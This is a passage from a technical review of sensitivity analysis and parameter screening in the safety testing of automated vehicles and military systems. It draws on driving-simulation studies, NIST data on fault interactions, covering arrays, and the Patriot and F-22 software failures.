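Besides dropping settings, the team narrowed the ranges of settings. They divided each range into ten intervals, ran a small Morris study in each, and trimmed intervals from the ends if the setting hardly affected the score there. This took about 10,000 runs. Trimming makes sense for tuning, because there is little to gain from adjusting a setting where it has no effect. In a search for failures it could be a serious mistake, because the output can be bad throughout an interval where it hardly changes.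 For example, if a vessel collides at every sensor delay above one and a half seconds, with about the same closest distance each time, the delay would have almost no measured effect in that interval.

Fraikin and colleagues did not search for failures afterwards, but they suggest using the method when creating test scenarios. This would probably require screening each type of scenario separately and replacing the comfort score with a measure of failure.

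### Deciding which radar effects to simulate

Radar simulations can be very slow because they trace how radio waves reflect from surrounding objects. In *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing*, Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2020) wanted to find out which radar effects need detailed modelling and which an engineer can simplify.

They recorded a real car driving a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar. They then simulated the same drive 390 times with different values for six parameters of the radar model, including noise, antenna gain and how strongly the car reflects the signal. An algorithm grouped the radar detections into objects, and the output they studied was the distance between the centres of the groups in the real and simulated data.

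No parameter was dominant, and Ngo and colleagues concluded that they could not neglect any of the six because the interactions were consistently strong. The estimates must be rough, because there were only 65 runs for each parameter. Even so, a team that looked only at the first-order indices might have dropped some.

The importance of a parameter also depended on how the team summarised each drive. They calculated the indices for the smallest, average and largest distance between the group centres over the drive. The strength of the car's reflection had the least influence on its own when they used the largest distance. The study varied only the radar model, not the scenario, so its results apply to that one driving pattern.

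### An emergency-braking test with a cyclist

Some safety tests fix scenario parameters so that different cars face the same conditions. In one test by Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, a cyclist crosses the road from behind an obstacle and the car must brake by itself. The protocol sets the cyclist's speed at 15 km/h.

In *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation*, Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues (2023) simulated this test, varying seven inputs: the speeds of the car and the cyclist, the slope of the road, the length and width of the bicycle, and the obstacle's position in two directions. They made 4,000 runs spread evenly over the input ranges. The output was the distance between the stopped car and the expected point of impact, negative if the car stopped too late.

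Their screening method, called PAWN, compares distributions instead of variances:

1. Divide the range of one input into 20 slices.
2. Compare the distribution of stopping distances in each slice with the distribution over all runs, and record the largest gap between them.
3. Take the median of the 20 gaps as the input's score.
4. Compare it with the score of a dummy input.

The cyclist's speed scored 0.365, the car's speed 0.320 and the slope 0.113. The other four inputs scored below the dummy. Coppola and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the part of the distribution with negative stopping distances. The car's speed now scored higher than the cyclist's, and the same four inputs still scored below the dummy.

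In the second calculation, the gap at a stopping distance of zero is a difference in the probability of failure. This makes the calculation close to the target sensitivity analysis described earlier, and better evidence about failures than most screening studies provide. Like regional sensitivity analysis, it could still miss an input that acts only in combination with others. The obstacle's position may be one, because it affects when the radar first detects the cyclist, and that might matter only at certain speeds. Coppola and colleagues say that nothing can be concluded about an input that does not clearly score above the dummy.

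With fewer than 500 runs, the road slope's score was similar to those of the four unimportant inputs, and it separated from them only as the sample grew. Coppola and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of just over 500 runs for this method. A team that stopped there might have dropped the slope, even though a car takes longer to stop when going downhill.

When Coppola and colleagues simulated the Euro NCAP conditions on a grid of 54 runs, 10 runs (19%) failed. In their wider space, 1,213 of the 4,000 runs (30%) failed, and the worst overrun was 6.8 metres instead of 2.7. The difference in failure rates depends heavily on the ranges chosen. The cyclist's speed went up to 40 km/h, which is very fast for most cyclists, so the choice of range partly explains the higher rate. Failures outnumbered passes above about 30 km/h, and this result is more informative than the difference in rates because a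 test at 15 km/h does not cover those speeds.

As with the engine controller, an input that had been fixed by convention turned out to matter a great deal. Coppola and colleagues ran no further search after the screening, so the study does not show what would happen if testers fixed the four low-scoring inputs.

### A near-zero index for a dangerous gap

In a study by Khatun, Litagin and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles*, a car on a motorway moves into the left lane in front of another vehicle. The team varied four inputs and used the time to collision as the output for a Sobol study. Its largest sample took 60,000 runs. They then looked for the range of each input that avoided collisions:

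| Input | Total index | Range tested | Range judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car changing lane | 0.856 | 100–160 km/h | 100–160 km/h |
| Speed of the vehicle behind | 0.826 | 120–160 km/h | 120–145 km/h |
| Gap between them | 0.0001 | 0–80 m | 64–80 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 0.0001 | 1–3 s | 1–3 s |

The gap had almost no influence according to its index, but Khatun and colleagues judged only a fifth of its tested range safe. Testers following the usual 0.01 rule would have dropped the gap from the search. If they had fixed it at the study's initial value of 65 metres, the whole search would have stayed within that safe range.

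The mismatch may have arisen because the two stages used different outputs. The index describes variation in the time to collision, whereas the safe range depends on whether a collision happened. The index itself may also have been unreliable. Khatun and colleagues tried four formulas for the total index. Two gave 0.0001 for the gap and the other two gave about 0.10. In a smaller sample, two of the formulas gave around −0.5, although a share of variance cannot be negative.

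The team also calculated indices for traffic that drones had filmed on a German motorway. The most influential input there was the speed of the vehicle behind, while in the evenly spread sample it was the speed of the car changing lane. They had to leave out the duration of the lane change because they couldn't extract it from the recordings. Missing data is another common reason for losing a parameter, regardless of its importance, and a sensitivity study can't detect the loss because it never includes the parameter.

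Khatun and colleagues used the indices only to decide the order in which to examine the inputs. All four inputs stayed in the analysis, so the gap's small index did no harm.

### Scenario parameters in UN Regulation 157

Regulators also decide which parameters a scenario has. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and take over the driving for part of a journey. It requires these systems to cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide which collisions are preventable, it compares the system with a simulated skilled driver in three types of scenario: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, or the vehicle ahead brakes.

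According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, the regulation and many research papers select the parameters of these scenarios without further explanation. Their comparison with recorded traffic, described earlier for vehicles that move out of the lane, also covered braking. As in the regulation, they represented each braking manoeuvre by the initial speed of the vehicle ahead, its final speed and its average deceleration. This representation did poorly in most of their comparisons, mainly because it missed many of the failures that occurred with the recorded braking.

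Two vehicles can slow down by the same amount at the same average rate even if one brakes gently and then hard and the other hard and then gently. The three numbers are identical for both, so a search over them cannot distinguish the two manoeuvres. De Gelder and Op den Camp did better with a statistical method that finds a few typical curves and describes each recorded manoeuvre as a mixture of them. With five numbers, the method gave the best results for braking in every comparison.

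The same method did poorly with five numbers when the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, at least for the two driver models that anticipate danger early and so seldom fail. It chooses curves that preserve as much of the variation in the recorded movements as possible, which does not necessarily preserve the failures. Variance-based screening has much the same weakness, although here the analyst reduces the description of the traffic without looking at the output.

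De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen parameters, based on the system, the type of scenario and the measure of safety. That seems sensible, since the best description differed between driver models even for the same recorded traffic. But it would complicate approval, because two manufacturers might need different parameters for the same test.

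### Screening for a production car

BMW used factor screening in the safety work for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The approach appears in Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. Its purpose is to find the conditions that most affect each uncertain part of the system, such as the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle:

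1. Specialists list the factors that might matter and the range of each.
2. They choose an experimental design, such as a Plackett-Burman or definitive screening design.
3. Test drivers carry out the experiments on a track and record the raw sensor data.
4. Engineers feed the recordings through the vehicle's software and calculate the results.
5. They fit a regression model and choose the factors to keep. If they are in doubt, they keep a factor or run more experiments.

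After a software update, engineers can run the new version on the same recordings and repeat the screening without returning to the track. This works for detecting obstacles, but if the new software would have steered the car differently, the recordings no longer show what the sensors would have seen.

Werling and colleagues use an invented example to show why the experimental design matters. An obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the factors are its position, its orientation, the car's speed and the rain. One design starts with every factor at its low value and raises one at a time, repeating each combination 20 times for a total of 100 experiments. Another tests all 16 combinations of low and high values six times each, for a total of 96. The effect of orientation is clear with the second design but not significant with the first.

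The one-at-a-time test found no effect from the obstacle's orientation because it changed the orientation only at low speed. In the formula behind the example, the detection distance contains the terms −2*x*₂ − 2*x*₂*x*₃, where *x*₂ is the orientation and *x*₃ the speed, each coded as −1 for low and +1 for high. At low speed these terms cancel, so turning the obstacle changes nothing. At high speed they add up to −4*x*₂, so turning the obstacle from low to high lowers the detection distance by 8 units.

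This interaction is easy to find with the right design because it is strong at one of the two speeds tested. Both designs would miss a narrow failure region between the low and high values. Werling and colleagues rely on the principle that most systems depend on a few main effects and low-order interactions, but they state that an experiment can never confirm that a factor has exactly zero influence.

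They also recommend keeping a weak factor if it affects several parts that are meant to back each other up. Suppose radar and laser sensors each miss one obstacle in a thousand, but in one encounter in a thousand, heavy spray raises both rates to one in ten. Spray raises each sensor's average miss rate only from 0.0010 to 0.0011, which a screening study would probably overlook. But it raises the chance that both sensors miss the same obstacle from about one in a million to eleven in a million, which screening each sensor separately would not show.

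The framework estimates how often injuries would occur, and BMW compares that estimate with an acceptable level. Werling and colleagues do not claim that it finds every failure. Wrongly dropping a factor would therefore make the estimate less accurate, perhaps by a lot, but a single missed failure would not refute the argument, as it would refute a claim to have found them all. They also acknowledge that development may overlook some hazards. They recommend monitoring cars after sale and give the example of a team that examines every automatic safety manoeuvre in the fleet and can shut the function down where the manoeuvres cluster.

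### Military systems

At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Mullins and colleagues developed an adaptive search that starts after someone has chosen the parameters. In their six-parameter problem, the search varied the positions of the three obstacles but not their number or size. Its map of the boundary, however accurate, therefore does not cover a fourth obstacle or a smaller one.

Suppose the testers of a naval surface vessel want to screen six obstacle coordinates and the ten weather factors in the US Department of Defense's guidebook. A Morris study with 20 trajectories would need 20 × 17 = 340 runs, which would take six weeks on one machine at three hours per simulated mission.

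A 20-run Plackett-Burman design can handle up to 19 factors, so it would screen the same 16 in two and a half days. When simulations are slow, testers therefore have a strong reason to use the designs that are worst at separating interactions from main effects. Running missions in parallel would weaken that reason, if the testers have enough copies of the vehicle's software and, where necessary, its hardware.

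The usual argument that a tiny failure region hardly matters is weaker in military tests, because an opponent can choose some of the conditions, such as the direction and timing of an approach. If wind and traffic determine the conditions, those in a region that fills a millionth of the space may almost never occur. But once an opponent discovers a combination that defeats the system, it may occur in every encounter. A sensitivity index that averages over randomly chosen approaches does not describe that situation, no matter how many runs the testers use to estimate it.

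When an opponent controls a parameter, testers would do better to search for its worst value at each combination of the other parameters' values. They could still use screening to decide where to search first, as Matinnejad and colleagues did, while leaving every parameter the opponent controls free to vary.

### Measuring the failures that screening loses

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026), a review by a French research institute and industrial partners including Renault and Stellantis, warns that the error from wrongly dropping an input would carry through every later analysis. It describes a version of the Morris method that takes more samples for the inputs that seem least important, where a mistake is most likely. The extra samples help only if they reach the scenarios where the input matters, and very few would in the six-input counterexample.

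The screening studies differ mainly in what the analysts did next:

| Study | Inputs screened | Inputs that seemed unimportant | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matinnejad and colleagues | 8 controller inputs | 4 or 5, depending on the requirement | Failure search in which all inputs could vary |
| Fraikin and colleagues | 8 planner settings | 1 to 7, depending on the manoeuvre | Sobol check for one manoeuvre |
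| Ngo and colleagues | 6 radar parameters | None | No failure search |
| Coppola and colleagues | 7 scenario parameters | 4 | Comparison with the Euro NCAP conditions |
| Khatun and colleagues | 4 scenario parameters | 2, by two of the four formulas | Search for safe ranges of all four |

The good results in this group are therefore weak support for fixing inputs before a failure search. Only one study found a new failure after screening, and it left the unimportant inputs free. The evidence that fixing can hide failures is also indirect, because the inputs in the engine tests and the Euro NCAP protocol were fixed by convention rather than by screening. Screening might well have kept those inputs in the search, and for the engine controller it did keep some.

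An analyst could measure directly how many failures are lost by fixing inputs, without a large new experiment. The cyclist simulation already has 1,213 failing runs and four inputs that seemed not to matter. The analyst could rerun those 1,213 scenarios with the four inputs fixed and the other three unchanged. Any scenario that now passed would be a failure that a search of the reduced space would miss. If all of them still failed, the analyst could use the same 3/*n* rule as for paired checks to conclude, with roughly 95% confidence, that fixing the four inputs loses at most about 0.25% of the failures.

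The analyst should also try several sets of fixed values, since failures that occur with an obstacle close to the road might disappear when it is placed farther away. If some failures disappeared, their locations would matter as much as their number. Losing a few along the edge of a known failure region would only shift its boundary slightly, but losing the same number in a separate cluster could mean that the reduced search had missed an entire region.

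## What recorded failures show about interactions and omitted conditions

The counterexample fails only when three inputs are in narrow bands at once. How often do real systems fail that way? Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have used bug reports and product recalls to count how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

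### How many conditions a failure takes

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data. They compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices and for early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, added network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program in which researchers had planted the faults on purpose. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions:

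| System | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance (planted) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

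No failure needed more than six conditions, and only the browser and the web server had failures that needed six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the limit of six still holds for all, or nearly all, of the failures in thousands of reports.

One possible explanation is that few decisions in a program depend on many variables. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei counted the variables in 7,685 branching expressions in aircraft software. About 74% contained a single variable and 94% contained at most two. Only 19 expressions had more than six variables, and the largest number in any expression was 19. Failures mostly needed more conditions than a typical branch contains, probably because a run may have to pass through several branches to reach the faulty code.

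That explanation doesn't apply to learned systems, because a neural network's behaviour doesn't come from branches with a few variables each. There is also much less evidence on such systems. The main example in NIST's *Autonomous Systems* is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which NIST attributes to a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. NIST also cites a 2023 experiment on automated driving by Klück and colleagues, in which tests of all three-way combinations found every listed type of fault, while search-based and random testing sometimes missed some.

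*Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021) tested two steering networks with pairs of changes to road images. It measured how many neurons the images activated, not how many conditions a failure required. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, gives credit for covering pairs of categories because failures often come from context and behaviour together. This is a reasonable design choice, but it doesn't establish how many conditions failures require.

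The number of conditions may also grow with the number of autonomous vehicles in a scenario. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* that the common approach of testing one such vehicle in preset traffic misses critical behaviours that emerge when several interact. This approach in effect treats the number of autonomous vehicles as a parameter fixed at 1.

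### Covering arrays

If nearly every fault is triggered by three or fewer conditions, testers can find most faults without running every combination of all the parameters. The tests only have to include every combination of values for each set of three parameters. A list of tests that does this is called a covering array, and covering arrays can also be built for sets of other sizes.

With three on/off switches, four tests cover every pair of settings:

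| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Each test covers many three-way combinations, so the reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. For ten on/off parameters, 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three parameters, while testing every combination of all ten takes 1,024. For 34 such parameters, the numbers are 33 and 17 billion.

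Covering every combination of values for any *t* of *k* parameters, with *v* values each, generally takes a number of tests roughly proportional to *v*^*t* × log *k*. Going from six parameters to twelve therefore increases the number of tests by only about 40%, whereas a full grid with ten values per parameter would become a million times larger. This gives testers who use covering arrays much less reason to drop parameters, which is the most useful consequence of the NIST data for failure testing.

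### Why the data do not justify dropping parameters

Only a few parameters matter to any one failure, but different failures involve different parameters, so this doesn't justify leaving the rest out. Suppose a system has 20 parameters and the testers fix ten. If a fault involves three parameters that are equally likely to be any of the 20, there is only an 11% chance that all three still vary. Screening should do better than fixing ten at random, but mainly when the parameters behind the fault also have visible effects elsewhere.

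Counting the conditions behind a failure also doesn't show how narrow each one is. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Suppose 0 is one of 20 altitude settings, and a tenth of the flow range is below 2.2. The failure then occupies 0.5% of the space of altitude and flow settings. If altitude has no other effect, changing it at random alters the result in about 1% of pairs of runs, so a screening study with 50 pairs would probably detect no effect from altitude.

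By the same count, the block in the counterexample is an ordinary three-condition fault, and its shape is also realistic. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes several studies in which failing inputs clustered in connected regions. One, by Bishop, found that the large majority of detected faults produced regions with sharp edges. These findings don't show how often real regions are as small as the block.

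### What it would take to cover the counterexample

If each of the six inputs is divided into 20 intervals of 0.05, any three inputs have 20³ = 8,000 combinations of intervals. Each run covers one of these, so covering all the combinations for every triple takes at least 8,000 runs, and an array of exactly that size exists for six inputs. One of its runs must have *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ all between 0.40 and 0.45, so the testers are certain to see the failure. The Sobol study described earlier takes the same number of runs but has a 55% chance of containing no failure.

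However, the certainty depends on the intervals lining up with the block. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes driving tests that cover combinations of intervals and then draw a random value within each one. If the block lies half in one interval and half in the next on all three inputs, eight of the 8,000 triples touch it, and a run in any of those eight has only a one in eight chance of hitting it. The table compares this with other designs, using random values within intervals throughout:

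| Tests | Minimum runs | Chance of hitting the block |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, 20 intervals | 400 | 5% |
| All triples, 20 intervals that line up | 8,000 | 100% |
| All triples, 20 intervals that straddle the block | 8,000 | 66% |
| All triples, 40 intervals | 64,000 | 100% |
| All five-way combinations, 6 intervals | 7,776 | 63% |
| Purely random runs | 8,000 | 63% |

Forty intervals always work because a band 0.05 wide must contain at least one whole interval of 0.025. Using the middle of each of the 20 intervals every time also works and takes fewer runs, since values 0.05 apart cannot miss a band of that width. They could still miss a narrower band, and testers don't know the width in advance. With intervals of 0.01, covering all triples would take a million runs.

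For autonomous systems, NIST recommends testing all five-way to seven-way combinations. With 20 intervals per parameter, five-way coverage would take at least 3.2 million runs, or about six years on one machine, so testers would need much coarser intervals. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues considered five-way tests feasible with six classes of values per input. They call such testing "pseudoexhaustive" when inputs are continuous, because it assumes that if one value in a class passes, the others do too. For this block, five-way tests with six classes per input are hardly better than random ones.

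A slightly different failure would need more runs. If the drop in the margin were 0.25 instead of 1.3, runs in the block would fail only when *x*₁ was also below 0.05. The fault would then depend on four conditions, and covering four-way combinations with 20 intervals per parameter takes at least 160,000 runs, or 111 days. Vehicle controllers are also real-time software, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering combinations may work less well for such software, where a failure can depend on the order of events.

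### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Two military failures show that an input can be harmless over most of the range people expect but cause a failure in a small part of that range or outside it. There is no evidence that either failure followed a sensitivity study, so neither is an example of screening going wrong.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to the length of time the battery had been running. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a target would appear next, the computer had to convert this count into a form with only 24 bits, which introduced a small error. The error grew with running time and shifted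 the area where the radar looked for the target:

| Hours of continuous running | Shift in the search area |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 metres |
| 8 | 55 metres |
| 20 | 137 metres |
| 48 | 330 metres |
| 72 | 494 metres |
| 100 | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of running, the target would be outside the area. The designers had expected the system to be mobile and to operate for only a few hours at one location, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

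In tests of up to eight hours, running time would therefore have had no effect on whether the system lost a target for this reason. But the shift would still have been visible, growing by about 7 metres an hour. A sensitivity study could have detected this trend well before any failure, but only if its output was the size of the shift rather than whether the system lost the target.

Israeli users did detect the problem, using data recorders that American commanders had decided not to use for fear of causing a shutdown. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received their data, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Army officials corrected the software but assumed that other users were not running their systems for that long. They did not use the data to work out when tracking would fail. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours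 that meant. Restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented the problem. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The shift is also proportional to the target's speed. Engineers originally designed the Patriot for aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, while Scuds flew at about 3,750. At 1,500 miles per hour, the shift would have been 40% as large, so with a search area of the same size the battery might have kept tracking for about 50 hours instead of 20.

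### The F-22s at the 180th meridian

In February 2007, American F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment lost navigation and communications on the way from Hawaii to Japan. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), a NASA review, attributes the failure to crossing the 180th meridian, where longitude changes from west to east. The pilots followed tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. According to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), several pilots tried to restart the system without success, and engineers found the problem within hours and fixed it within days.

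The exact fault is less certain than in the Patriot case. The Air Force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), mentions only a software issue affecting navigation. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force declined to discuss specifics. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* attributes the fault to the jump in longitude rather than the change of date.

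If that is right, longitude made a difference only at the meridian. The squadron had already taken its aircraft from Virginia to Alaska, and it reached Hawaii without trouble, but all three places are on the same side of the meridian. Suppose testers had simulated 50 flights, each covering one degree of longitude from a random starting point. Each flight would have had a 1 in 360 chance of crossing the meridian, so there would have been only a 13% chance that any of them crossed it, whereas one deliberate crossing would have been enough to reveal the failure.

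The F-22 failure apparently needed one condition and the Patriot failure needed two, so both would be among the most common kinds of fault in the NIST data. But testing every pair of listed values would have missed the Patriot failure if the listed running times stopped at eight hours, and the F-22 failure if no listed route crossed the date line. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether realistic test flights were the better way to find the fault. Of the 55 incidents in that review, 40% involved missing code, often for situations nobody had anticipated. Prokop acknowledges that this classification is subjective and benefits from hindsight.

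### Failures missing from the records

These counts include only failures that someone noticed, reported and could explain. Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had enough detail for the researchers to count the conditions involved. In 106 of those 109 (97%), one or two conditions were enough to cause the failure. Those 106 are only 31% of all 342 recalls, and failures with complicated causes may well be more common among the recalls with too little detail to count.

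Faults that need many conditions are also less likely to show up. If each condition holds a tenth of the time, independently of the others, a two-condition fault appears in one of every 100 uses and a six-condition fault in one of every million. Even if there were equal numbers of both kinds, users would encounter the two-condition faults 10,000 times as often, but a claim of completeness has to cover both.

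Reports can also leave out conditions that were always present, which makes the counts too low. An engineer who had only seen the Patriot used against Scuds might record running time as the sole cause and overlook the target's speed. Some of the highest counts may instead be too high, because the researchers included conditions that some browser and server reports did not clearly show to be necessary.

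Testing and use may gradually remove the faults that need few conditions and leave those that need more. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest this as a reason why the NASA system, which was still in development, had so many simple faults. But the medical devices were already on the market, and an even larger share of their recorded failures needed only one or two conditions. Kuhn and his colleagues describe the data as "certainly not conclusive".

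The collision-avoidance program avoids some of these problems because the researchers knew about every planted fault, whether or not anyone would have noticed it in use. Two conditions could trigger 53% of its faults, the lowest share, and about a tenth needed five conditions. But it is only one program, and people chose which faults to plant.
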